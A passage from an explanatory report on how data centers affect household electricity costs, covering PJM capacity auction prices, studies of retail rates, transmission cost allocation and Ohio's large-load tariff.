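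In early 2025, PJM and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro agreed on a temporary price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175. The limits first applied to the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28, and PJM later extended them to two more. Prices have reached the cap in all three auctions held under it so far. The exact cap varies a little from year to year because it depends on how PJM rates a standard gas plant.

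The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows what a home would pay each month for 2 kW of demand at the peak, before adjustments.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Price without the cap | Auction total | Home with 2 kW at the peak, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | $1.74 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | $16.20 |
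| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $19.75 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $20.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $19.50 |

Without the cap, the last auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. Northern Illinois would have paid more than the rest of PJM, at $776.69 per megawatt-day. PJM calculated these prices from the offers it received, and suppliers might have bid differently in an uncapped auction. A market with no limit might also have charged more than the $554.72 PJM calculated, because that calculation still used PJM's ordinary demand curve for 2028/29, which has its own ceiling of about $550 across PJM.

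Once the price reaches the cap, more demand leaves PJM short of capacity instead of raising the price further. The cap spares customers part of the cost of new data centers, but it does not fix the shortage. In July, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its requirement, which left a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM (2026) said the shortfall did not necessarily mean it would be unable to meet demand, but that the grid would run with smaller reserves and more risk.

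### What a household pays

The companies that supply homes with power pay for capacity according to how much their customers use at the peak, and recover the money through rates. Suppose a home uses 2 kW, or 0.002 MW, at the peak. At $28.92 per megawatt-day, its capacity costs about 6 cents a day, or $1.74 over a 30-day month. At $325 per megawatt-day, it costs 65 cents a day, or $19.50 a month. The household's bill has gone up by almost $18 a month even though it uses as much electricity as before.

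The example leaves out several adjustments. If each megawatt of peak demand requires 0.94 MW of accredited capacity, the $19.50 falls to about $18.30. Prices can also differ by location. New Jersey paid $53.60 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 because power lines could not bring in enough cheaper capacity. Still, the example is close to what average customers have been paying. Capacity cost $19.61 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, or about $17 a month for a home with average use of about 875 kilowatt-hours a month.

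PJM's prices affect some customers more than others. Lahvis and colleagues write that New Jersey households bear the full effect because the state relies on PJM's markets for its power. A utility that owns its plants, or signed a long-term contract before prices rose, can shield its customers from much of the increase. Beer and colleagues report that customers in Pennsylvania and Maryland saw some of the largest rate increases in the region, partly because of capacity prices, while customers of Dominion, a Virginia utility with its own plants, saw only a minor effect. Because some utilities have their own plants or earlier contracts, customers will pay less at auction prices than the $16.4 billion auction total.

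Auction prices also take time to reach bills. The jump to $269.92 took effect in June 2025, and residents who spoke in July 2026 had just begun paying for capacity at the 2026/27 price. The price set in July 2026 will not apply until June 2028. The sixfold jump in the Aurora resident's bill between August and September 2025 must have had another cause, because the auction price was the same in both months. Even a home that used 10 kW at the peak would have owed only about $81 a month for capacity.

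### The market monitor's estimates

To estimate how much data centers add to the cost, Monitoring Analytics recalculates each auction with their demand removed from the forecast and everything else unchanged. It attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated totals to data centers. That difference was $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total for the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion for the last four auctions together.

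| Delivery year | Data centers in the forecast | Of which above existing demand | Cost attributed to them | Share of the total | Rise over the cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW | $9.3 billion | 63% | about 174% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% | 82% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW | $6.5 billion | 40% | 66% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW | $6.3 billion | 38% | about 62% |
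| All four | – | – | $29.4 billion | 46% | about 86% |

The last two columns describe the same dollars in different ways. Without data centers, the July auction would have cost $10.1 billion. Data centers added $6.3 billion, which is an increase of about 62% and a 38% share of the final $16.4 billion. News reports mostly quote the share, but the increase better answers a resident who asks how much more the capacity costs because of data centers.

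Data centers' share of the cost has fallen even as their forecast demand has almost tripled. Much of the decline is due to the cap, which has kept the actual total near $16 billion since 2026/27, while the estimated cost without data centers has risen from $5.4 billion in 2025/26 to $10.1 billion. The rise in that estimate also shows that capacity would have become more expensive without data centers. The monitor wrote in its July slides that "Not all of the increase in capacity market costs" came from data centers.

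An earlier total of $21.3 billion still appears in some articles. It covers only the first three auctions and leaves out data centers that already existed, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. Including existing data centers brings the total for those three auctions to $23.1 billion, and adding the $6.3 billion from the July auction brings it to $29.4 billion.

The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, first gave the July estimates in an email to Utility Dive and said a full analysis would follow in a few weeks. The monitor repeated the $29.4 billion total in its August half-year market report, according to Utility Dive (2026).

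These estimates measure the rise in capacity costs for all customers, including data centers, so households pay only part of it. If all 21,470 MW of data centers in the July forecast were built and paid in proportion to their share of peak demand, they would cover a little over $2 billion of the $16.4 billion. The extra cost to all other customers would then be roughly $4 billion, not $6.3 billion. If many of the data centers never open, the other customers will have to cover more of the increase.

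The effect on current bills is smaller than the auction percentages suggest, because capacity is only one part of the bill. The monitor estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through capacity costs in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total wholesale cost. For a home with average use, that would be just under $10 a month. Bowring says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, but the estimate does not include those effects.

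### Paying for data centers that do not exist yet

Most of the data center demand in these auctions is a forecast. In the December 2025 auction for 2027/28, data centers not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to the industry. Developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site, so the same project can appear more than once in utilities' plans. RTO Insider, a trade publication, warned that most current connection requests may never lead to a working data center.

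After the auction for 2027/28, PJM lowered its demand forecast for that year, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for such changes, but by then the main auction has set the price for most of the capacity.

This uncertainty weakens the claim that data centers already running caused the whole increase, but households pay the auction price whether or not the forecast comes true. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM in November 2026 to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction.

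### Plant closures, new rules and slow construction

Supply has also tightened. Beer and colleagues found that more than 9,000 MW of power plants, mostly coal and gas, closed in PJM from 2023 to 2025. Companies added 4,700 MW of gas plants and more than 10,000 MW of solar over the same period, but solar counts for much less in the auction because it produces little or nothing on winter mornings and after dark.

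Because many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM also began giving fossil fuel plants less credit toward its requirement. This reduced the grid's capacity on paper without any plants closing. PJM has raised its target reserve too, from 17.7% for 2024/25 to 20% for the last two auctions.

High prices have so far brought in very little new capacity, although they should encourage companies to build. The July auction attracted 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW in the auction before. New plants in PJM have typically taken about eight years to come online. Estimates of the cost of building a gas plant also rose from $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000 in 2026. Lahvis and colleagues add that investors are reluctant to commit to a plant that will run for decades when each auction guarantees the price for only one year.

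Beer and colleagues, of the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), tried to separate these causes of the jump from $28.92 to $269.92. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their report and reviewed it before publication. Beer and colleagues attribute $121 of the $241 increase, about half, to growth in peak demand. Supply constraints and rule changes together added about $171, while Dominion's return to the auction and a lower estimate of what new plants need to earn from capacity together took away about $50. Data centers made up about 93% of the forecast growth in demand.

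E3 and the monitor asked different questions about the same auction, so E3's "half" and the monitor's attribution of 63% of the cost to data centers can both be right. E3 looked at what had changed since the previous auction, when peak demand was 3,200 MW lower. The monitor removed all 7,927 MW of data center demand from its calculation, including demand from data centers that had been running for years.

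The monitor's and E3's methods also divide a price increase differently when its causes interact. Suppose demand growth alone would raise the price by $40, and plant closures alone would do the same, but both together raise it by $200 because they use up all the spare supply. Removing either cause would then save $160, or 80% of the increase. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the $120 that arises only when the causes combine. The monitor's method resembles this subtraction. E3 averages over every possible order in which the changes could have happened, which in this example assigns $100, or half, to each cause.

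Both methods are reasonable. The monitor's is more useful for estimating what would happen if data centers had to bring their own power, and E3's is more useful for explaining why prices jumped when they did. Neither supports the claim that data centers caused the entire increase, or that they had little to do with it. E3's estimate of one half applies only to 2025/26. For 2026/27, Beer and colleagues found that growth in peak demand drove much of the further increase that would have happened without the cap. For 2027/28, they could not separate the effect of demand growth from that of the lack of new supply.

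SemiAnalysis, which sells energy data, is more critical of PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that PJM's auction design and its models of supply and demand are the main reason for higher bills. They estimate that modeling errors cost residents $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. This argument and the monitor's estimates could both be right, because if PJM's rules make supply look scarcer than it is, each new data center has a larger effect on the price.

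### Massachusetts and central Illinois

These estimates do not apply to Massachusetts or central Illinois, because ISO New England and MISO buy capacity under their own rules and at their own prices. A shortage in PJM could affect prices in neighboring grids, because the grids trade power, but the monitor's reruns do not measure that effect.

In New England, spending on local wires and transmission lines deserves at least as much attention as data centers. Beer and colleagues cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of retail prices from 2019 to 2025, which found that spending on transmission, distribution and utility operations affected prices much more in New England, New York and California than elsewhere. Much of that spending replaced old equipment and protected the grid against storms. The study also linked demand growth to higher capacity prices in PJM, but in most states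 demand growth coincided with lower average retail prices.

A large data center could still raise energy or capacity prices in New England or MISO if it came online faster than new supply. The size of the increase would depend on each grid's spare capacity and auction rules. The future bill increases that worried Westfield residents are plausible, but residents cannot use PJM's experience to estimate how large they would be.

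## Whether data centers have raised retail electricity rates so far

Data centers have pushed up the price of capacity in PJM, but retail rates also cover fuel, power lines and many other costs, which a large new customer helps pay. Researchers disagree about whether data centers had raised or lowered the average American household's rate by 2024. Most estimates of the effect are within a few percent of zero, and few include data from after June 2025, when PJM customers began paying the first of the much higher capacity prices.

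### Why more demand can lower rates

A utility's average rate is its total cost divided by the electricity it sells:

average rate = (fixed costs + variable costs) ÷ megawatt-hours sold

Fixed costs, such as paying off power plants and lines, stay about the same however much electricity customers use. Variable costs, mainly fuel, rise with use.

Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $600 million a year and variable costs of $40 per megawatt-hour. Its average rate is $100 per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a data center opens and uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year, a steady 114 megawatts. The table shows how the average rate changes under different conditions.

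| | Fixed costs | Variable costs | Megawatt-hours sold | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $600 million | $400 million | 10 million | $100.00 |
| Existing plants and lines have room | $600 million | $440 million | 11 million | $94.55 |
| Utility must build, at $90 million a year | $690 million | $440 million | 11 million | $102.73 |
| Wholesale price rises by $8 | $600 million | $528 million | 11 million | $102.55 |

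If the utility has spare capacity, the data center costs it $40 million in fuel, and everyone's rate falls by 5.5%. If the utility has to build plants and lines that cost $90 million a year, the rate rises by 2.7%. At $60 million a year, the rate stays the same, because each new megawatt-hour costs $100 to serve, which equals the old average.

The last row is for a utility that buys its power on a wholesale market, where a price increase applies to all 11 million megawatt-hours. An increase of $5.45 per megawatt-hour is enough to cancel the benefit of sharing the fixed costs.

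In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue that new demand should usually lower rates even when a utility has to build new power plants. They estimate the fixed cost of a new gas plant at less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, including a reserve and the recent jump in equipment prices. Adding a wholesale price of about 4 cents gives a total of less than 8 cents, well below an average retail rate of 12 cents. But the calculation uses wholesale and retail prices from 2014 to 2016 and leaves out the cost of new power lines. In PJM, energy alone averaged 7.3 cents in the first half of 2026, so the margin there is probably much smaller now.

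### Prices in fast-growing states

From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest. Wiser (2025), in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, puts the drop in those states at more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Prices often rose where demand shrank. Wiser works at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which did the research with the consultancy Brattle and funding from the US Department of Energy.

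Wiser explains this with the fixed-cost argument. Most of the growth in utilities' costs in those years came from maintaining the system, and states with growing sales could spread that cost over more electricity. North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska added a lot of commercial and industrial demand while their inflation-adjusted prices fell, and households there were not left worse off. These states also had plenty of cheap energy, which other states may lack.

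Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extended the laboratory's data through 2025. The pattern seemed to hold even for states with a lot of data center demand, according to ESIG's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of conference slides on this research. Beer and colleagues note that PJM was the exception. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) now describes the relationship between demand growth and prices as "mixed and uncertain".

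These comparisons cannot show that growth in demand caused the lower prices. Developers look for cheap power, so data centers may have gone to states where prices would have stayed low anyway. High prices can also reduce demand by encouraging customers to use less or leave. In California, for example, rates rose mainly because of wildfire costs rather than falling demand.

### EPRI's estimate and the 1947 highway plan

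Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying an instrumental variable to state-level data on data center capacity and residential rates from 2015 to 2024. They wrote their paper for EPRI, a research group that Latitude Media, an energy news site, describes as utility-owned.

An instrumental variable is something that affects where data centers go but has no other link to electricity prices. Researchers use it to predict differences in data center growth, then check whether prices moved with the predicted differences alone. This leaves out sites that developers chose because power was cheap.

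Watten and colleagues' instrument was the number of interstate highway miles that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Telecom companies laid much of their fiber-optic cable along the interstates, and data centers need fiber, so states with more miles in the plan tended to get more data centers. Electricity prices in 2020 could not have influenced a plan made in 1947. Highway miles also correlate with population and business activity, which can affect prices, so the researchers controlled for both.

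They report that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. In a summary for EPRI, Watten and colleagues round this to 4%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because in the model 1% more capacity lowers rates by 0.035%, which compounds to about 2.4% over a doubling.

The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, scoring 7.9 on a standard test where researchers usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues' confidence interval allows for this weakness and still excludes zero. But when they compared each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, the effect shrank to 0.3%. It was zero when they looked at year-to-year changes, and they take this as a sign that the savings need time to appear.

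Another problem is that their best-known figure, a 6% fall in rates from 2019 to 2024, applies the estimate for the whole decade to its last few years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would suggest a fall of around 3%.

The method also relies on comparing different states within a region, such as Virginia with the Carolinas, because the 1947 plan never changes. The researchers therefore have to assume that states with long highway networks don't have cheaper power for some other reason, such as more open land for power plants. Nobody can fully test that assumption, and if it is wrong, they will wrongly credit data centers for the lower prices.

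### Studies that found increases

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties where a data center opened with counties where none did, using prices from three years before to three years after each opening. Electricity prices rose by about 5% where the researchers could measure the effect cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* (2026). Beer and colleagues break down the increase by customer type, with industrial rates rising by 6.6% and residential and commercial rates by 3.6% each.

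"Cleanly" here refers to counties that share a utility with few other counties. A utility usually charges the same rates across its whole territory, so if a data center raises them, customers in the neighboring county pay more too, and comparing the two counties doesn't reveal the increase. In counties that share a utility with many others, Yue and Zeng's estimates were weaker or not statistically significant. Their results may also be less relevant to today's projects, because the median data center they studied was only 10 MW. If data centers tend to open in counties that are already growing fast, some of the price increase may come from that growth.

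Comparing utilities avoids the problem of shared rates. Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) linked data center openings to utilities' prices and investments in *Who Pays for Growth?*, a working paper revised in October. They found that an opening raised residential rates by 2.1% and average rates for all customers by 2.7%. Average rates rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, which are private companies that earn a regulated return on what they build. The increases were smaller where data centers led to fuller use of the existing system, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

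Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) found a smaller increase in data that run through 2025. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA) issue brief that one of them co-wrote, reports that residential prices were 0.62% higher when a utility's data center capacity doubled, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant increase at investor-owned ones. Meeks and colleagues found nearly the reverse, and neither result explains the other. The USC researchers describe their result as an association, not proof of cause.

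Kiran Garimella's team at Rutgers University studied household bills instead of rates, using a census survey that asks people what they pay. *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that bills were $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes that got a data center than in those that did not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among places where bills had been similar beforehand, the difference fell to 90 cents and was no longer significant. The team also found no significant effect when it compared whole utility territories.

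| Study | Places and years | Estimated effect on households | Institution or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle | States, 2019–2025 | Lower real prices where demand grew, except in PJM | US Department of Energy |
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Rates 3.5% lower for a doubling of capacity, as reported | EPRI |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties, 2010–2024 | Rates 3.6% higher in some counties | Georgia Tech |
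| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Rates 2.1% higher after an opening | Published by an MIT research center |
| USC researchers | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Rates 0.62% higher for a doubling of capacity | USC, with the NCEA brief |
| Garimella's team | ZIP codes in 24 states, 2014–2024 | No robust effect on bills | Rutgers |

Whether researchers find that data centers raise or lower electricity prices can depend on which places they compare. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found higher electricity prices in counties where the data center business had grown more from 1995 to 2020. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the difference almost disappeared. In a revised version with a new instrumental variable, they again found price increases, but only some time after the data centers had arrived.

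### What these comparisons miss

All of these studies measure the difference between places with more and fewer data centers, so they are poorly suited to detecting an increase that affects both. For example, a higher capacity price in PJM also affects counties without data centers, so a comparison between counties would find little or no difference. Garimella makes this point about New Jersey, where the main risk is probably the regional market rather than nearby data centers.

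Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers affect rates in neighboring states and report in their summary that they found no evidence of an effect. But the highway plan predicted neighbors' data centers so poorly that the confidence interval had no limits in either direction, so the test could not have ruled out a large increase.

In an average, rate increases at some utilities can also cancel out decreases at others. A utility with spare power plants may lower its rates while a neighboring one has to build plants and raises its rates. This may partly explain why the national estimates are so small.

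The most important limit of this evidence is the period it covers. Garimella's sample consists mostly of traditional data centers from before the AI boom, and the capacity price in PJM was still low in 2024. Costs also reach customers slowly, because a utility has to build first and then ask its regulator for higher rates. Latitude Media points out that the grid still had excess capacity at the end of 2024, whereas many places now have to look for more. In the example, those places have moved from the row where the rate falls to the rows where it rises.

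### Whether households have subsidized data centers

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), examined who was paying for their power. The consultancy E3 did the cost analysis and concluded that data centers were paying their share of generation, transmission and distribution costs. It found no significant past or present shift of costs onto other customers.

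Rates can rise even when there is no cost shift. In the example where the utility has to build, the data center and the households all pay $102.73 per megawatt-hour. No customer subsidizes another, but a home that uses 10.5 megawatt-hours a year pays about $29 more than before. A resident who says data centers have raised the bill and an industry group that says data centers cover their own costs could both be right.

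JLARC's 2024 report projected, however, that data centers could put upward pressure on future residential bills if the state did not change how it designs rates. E3's analysis gave several reasons. Regulators update each customer group's share of costs only periodically, so households can overpay for a while when data centers grow quickly. Demand on this scale is also unlikely to lower rates soon unless utilities build power plants and lines before or as it arrives. Clusters of data centers can also congest local power lines, which raises wholesale prices nearby.

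Amazon paid for a separate E3 study of its data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. On average, each site paid its utility $3.4 million more than it cost to serve, money that could go toward lower rates for other customers. The study compared each site's payments with the utility's cost of serving that site, so it provides little evidence about what happens when many data centers arrive together and raise the market price for everyone.

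Companies with a stake in the outcome paid for several of the more reassuring reports, including the Amazon study and the review by Beer and colleagues, which the Data Center Coalition funded. That is a reason to check their methods, but not to dismiss their results. Federally funded work at Lawrence Berkeley also found that demand growth had mostly coincided with lower prices, and the review by Beer and colleagues reports the price increases that Yue and Zeng found.

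### Other reasons rates have gone up

Residential electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). This Columbia University literature review had support from Google.org, Google's charity. General inflation accounts for most of the rise since 2019. Utility Dive (2026) reports that residential rates were 33% higher in 2025 than in 2019 before adjusting for inflation, but that average retail prices for all customers were up only 3% after adjusting for it.

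Local distribution grids are one of the largest costs behind the increases. Utilities' yearly investment in them grew by 160% from 2003 to 2023, to $50.9 billion. Most of it went to replacing old equipment, protecting the grid from extreme weather and connecting renewable power, rather than extending service to new areas. About 70% of US power transformers are at least 25 years old. Equipment has also become more expensive, partly because copper costs about 50% more than in 2016.

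Disasters add a lot to electricity rates in some states. Wildfire costs account for about 17% of what California's utilities need to collect, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Central Maine Power's average residential customer is paying about $20 a month for repairs after the 2024 winter storms. Natural gas prices also affect rates, especially where gas plants supply much of the power.

Massachusetts is not in PJM, but its residential electricity rate rose more from 2019 to 2025 than any other state's except California's and Maine's. The increase was 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, not adjusted for inflation, which adds $48 a month to the bill for a home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours. The people in Westfield who complained about utility costs were describing a real increase, but there is little evidence that data centers caused much of it.

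More rate increases are likely whatever happens to data centers. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in 2025, more than double the $8.2 billion they requested in 2019. Rivera Rivota and colleagues think that demand growth is one of several causes, that it is becoming more important, and that its effect depends on how fast the grid expands and who pays for the expansion.

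### How small past effects fit with large capacity costs

The market monitor's estimates for PJM and the national studies mostly describe different years. Four of the six studies in the table end in 2024, before the first big capacity price took effect. Wiser uses more recent figures and reports that retail prices rose by as much as 19% in parts of PJM between July 2024 and July 2025. Capacity prices were one of the causes of those increases.

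DeCourcey and Saraswat, consultants who wrote for the utilities' trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of the PJM region.

Proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM's auctions, as the research firm Rhodium Group also finds, but they don't buy electricity or help pay for power lines until they open. In the example, a wholesale increase of $5.45 per megawatt-hour canceled the benefit of a customer that added 10% to sales. The market monitor's estimate for capacity costs alone is $11.11, about twice as much.

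How a utility gets its power also matters. A utility that owns its plants can spread their cost over more sales, which may help explain why Virginia's rates rose no faster than average through 2024. Meeks and colleagues found larger increases in restructured markets, where utilities generally buy power instead of producing it. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a November modeling study partly funded by the Department of Energy, concludes that wholesale prices may also affect household electricity costs more than new wires do in the years ahead.

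Data centers are therefore probably making electricity more expensive for households in Maryland and northern Illinois, even if they had not done so for the average American household by 2024.

Fixed costs can also raise households' rates if the expected demand never arrives. Watten and colleagues warn that utilities would then have to recover the cost of new plants and lines from fewer sales than planned. If the utility in the example spent its $90 million a year and the data center never opened, the average rate would rise from $100 to $109 per megawatt-hour, more than in any row of the table.

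## How utilities decide who pays for new power lines and plants

A data center usually pays for equipment that serves it alone, such as its own substation. Households are more likely to bear the cost of high-voltage lines shared across a region and of equipment that a utility builds for demand that never arrives. Some utilities now have special price schedules for very large customers, called large-load tariffs, which require a data center to pay for most of the capacity it reserved even if it uses much less. These tariffs can protect a utility's other customers while the contract lasts, but they do not change how PJM divides the cost of regional lines among its states.

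### From application to household bill

A developer who wants 100 MW for a new data center in central Ohio must own, lease or have an option on the site and pay $100,000 for a load study, according to *Data Center Tariff*, an applicant guide published by AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. Engineers then work out whether the existing lines and transformers can carry another 100 MW and, if not, what the utility would have to build. AEP Ohio tries to finish the study within 45 days, or 60 if the regional grid also needs upgrades.

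The developer then has 60 days to sign two agreements. One requires it to repay all construction costs if it cancels the project before service begins or delays it by more than a year. The other is a long-term contract for electric service. AEP Ohio includes the data center in the demand forecast it gives PJM, which plans any regional lines the project needs.

A large data center normally takes power from high-voltage lines through its own substation, which lowers the voltage. If the developer pays for the substation up front, other customers pay none of that cost, even if the data center fails. If the utility pays and recovers the money through rates over several decades, other customers could have to cover the remaining cost if the data center closes before then.

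The new demand may also overload lines many miles away. PJM divides the cost of regional upgrades among zones, which roughly match the territories of its utilities, and households in each zone pay part of their zone's share. People can therefore end up paying for upgrades needed to serve a data center in another state.

Utilities pass the costs of the local system on to households through a rate case before the state utility commission. The commission decides how much the utility may collect in total to cover its operating costs, pay off past investments and give investors a return. It then divides the total among classes of customers, such as homes, small businesses and industry. Commissioners can refuse costs they consider imprudent, leaving shareholders to pay. But a utility that built for a customer with a signed contract can usually argue that the spending was reasonable at the time.

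How much a data center pays depends heavily on the formula for dividing costs. Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW, while the utility's homes average 200 MW and peak at 500 MW. The data center accounts for a third of the two groups' electricity use but only a sixth of their peak demand. It would pay half as much if the utility split a cost by peak demand rather than by electricity use. Using peak demand makes sense for power lines, because utilities size them for the busiest hours.

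Where a utility owns power plants, as Dominion does in Virginia, the cost of new plants also goes through the rate case. In Maryland, Illinois and Massachusetts, most households pay for new plants mainly through wholesale prices.

### Maryland's share of PJM's regional lines

For lines of 500 kilovolts or more, PJM divides half the cost among zones by their share of total demand, and the other half using a model that predicts which zones will use the power flowing through the line. On a $1 billion line, a zone with 5% of PJM's demand pays $25 million of the first half, regardless of where the new data centers are.

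The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents residential utility customers, challenged this formula in a complaint to FERC in May. PJM had approved more than $22 billion of regional projects in three rounds of planning and assigned about $2 billion of the cost to Maryland. The agency argues that data centers outside Maryland, especially those in Virginia, created most of the need for these projects.

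Maryland's Office of People's Counsel (OPC) expects the projects to add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. Households would pay $823 million of that, or about $345 for the average residential customer, according to the agency's summary, *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules*. That is just under $3 a month. By comparison, the market monitor's estimate implies that data centers added nearly $10 a month through capacity costs in early 2026. A study for the agency projects that Maryland could become responsible for another $5.4 billion of transmission projects built from 2031 to 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the previous 20 years.

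The complaint is easier to defend for about $680 million of Maryland's $2 billion. That amount comes from the half that PJM divides according to total demand, regardless of who caused the need for a line. The other $1.3 billion comes from the power-flow model, which predicts that Marylanders will use the new lines. The agency replies that PJM misapplies the model and relies on speculative forecasts of data center demand. If those forecasts are wrong, the predicted flows could be wrong too, but new high-voltage lines may still bring Maryland some benefit.

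The agency wants PJM to charge these costs to the zones where the data centers are. It also suggests that FERC could eventually make large data centers pay directly for all the upgrades they cause.

### What happens when the demand does not arrive

A stranded cost is the unpaid part of an investment that customers no longer need. Suppose a utility's power lines cost $90 million a year, and it divides that cost among customers according to their peak demand, which totals 900 MW. Customers pay $100,000 a year for each megawatt. The utility then spends another $10 million a year on lines for a 100 MW data center.

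| | Demand that shares the cost | Yearly cost per MW | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 900 MW | $100,000 | – | $90.0 million |
| Data center uses 100 MW | 1,000 MW | $100,000 | $10.0 million | $90.0 million |
| It uses only 40 MW | 940 MW | $106,383 | $4.3 million | $95.7 million |
| It uses 40 MW but must pay for 82.5 MW | 982.5 MW | $101,781 | $8.4 million | $91.6 million |
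| It leaves and pays nothing | 900 MW | $111,111 | – | $100.0 million |

If the data center uses all 100 MW, nobody else pays more. If it uses 40 MW, the other customers pay an extra $5.7 million a year. If 200,000 homes account for 500 of the original 900 MW, they would pay $3.2 million of this, or $16 a year each. If the data center leaves, each home pays an extra $28 a year.

If a data center leaves early, the amount other customers pay depends mostly on how long the equipment takes to pay off. If the new lines cost $10 million a year for 30 years and the data center leaves after five, other customers pay $250 million over the next 25 years. This is close to a worst case, because the utility might find another customer for the lines, and the yearly cost of equipment usually falls as the utility pays it off.

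Federal regulators warned of the same risk in June, in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

### Ohio's large-load tariff

AEP Ohio's tariff took effect on July 23, 2025. The state's utility commission had adopted a settlement among the company, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, according to PUCO (2025), the commission itself. The tariff applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more, and it has four main protections:

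- **Minimum payments.** A data center with a 100 MW contract pays for at least 82.5 MW each month, even if it uses less. For contracts above about 117 MW, the minimum is 85%.
- **Contract length.** The contract lasts for eight years plus a period of up to four years in which the data center builds up to full use.
- **Collateral.** A customer without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of all its minimum payments. In the example, that would be roughly $50 million.
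- **Exit fee.** A customer can leave five years after the build-up period if it pays another 36 months of minimum charges. Since three years of the contract would then remain, leaving at the first opportunity costs about as much as staying.

In the fourth row of the table, Ohio's minimum cuts the extra cost to other customers from $5.7 million a year to $1.6 million. But the contract is much shorter than the life of the lines. If the data center left after five years of a 12-year contract, its remaining payments would reduce the $250 million that other customers owe to about $191 million. Most of the stranded cost in this example comes after the contract ends, so a longer contract or a larger payment up front would protect households better.

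The clearest evidence on how the tariff has worked is the drop in requests for power. Before the tariff took effect, 50 customers wanted a total of 30,000 MW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). AEP Ohio later told regulators that the new requirements had cut its projection of new demand to about 5,700 MW. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans) reports that the Ohio Manufacturers Association thinks the original figure was inflated and the company has only now given a realistic one.

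A lower forecast can keep the utility from building lines that nobody needs, but the drop doesn't show how many of the missing projects were speculative and how many were real ones that went elsewhere. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief from a free-market think tank, argues that the tariff risks driving investment to other states. A project that moved to Pennsylvania or northern Illinois would still raise demand in PJM, so Ohio households could lose the jobs and taxes without escaping the effect on wholesale prices.

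It is also too early to know whether the tariff's payments will still be made when a data center closes, because no contract under it can be more than about a year and a half old. Existing data centers are exempt for now. Because Ohio separates power generation from delivery, the minimum payments help pay for power lines, but everyone's bill still includes the higher capacity price.

### The promises from Atmosphere and Servistar

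In its July letter to the Montgomery County Council, Atmosphere promised to pay more than $70 million for its substation, The Banner reported. If the company pays the whole cost, households will owe nothing for the substation even if the campus closes early or never fills up.

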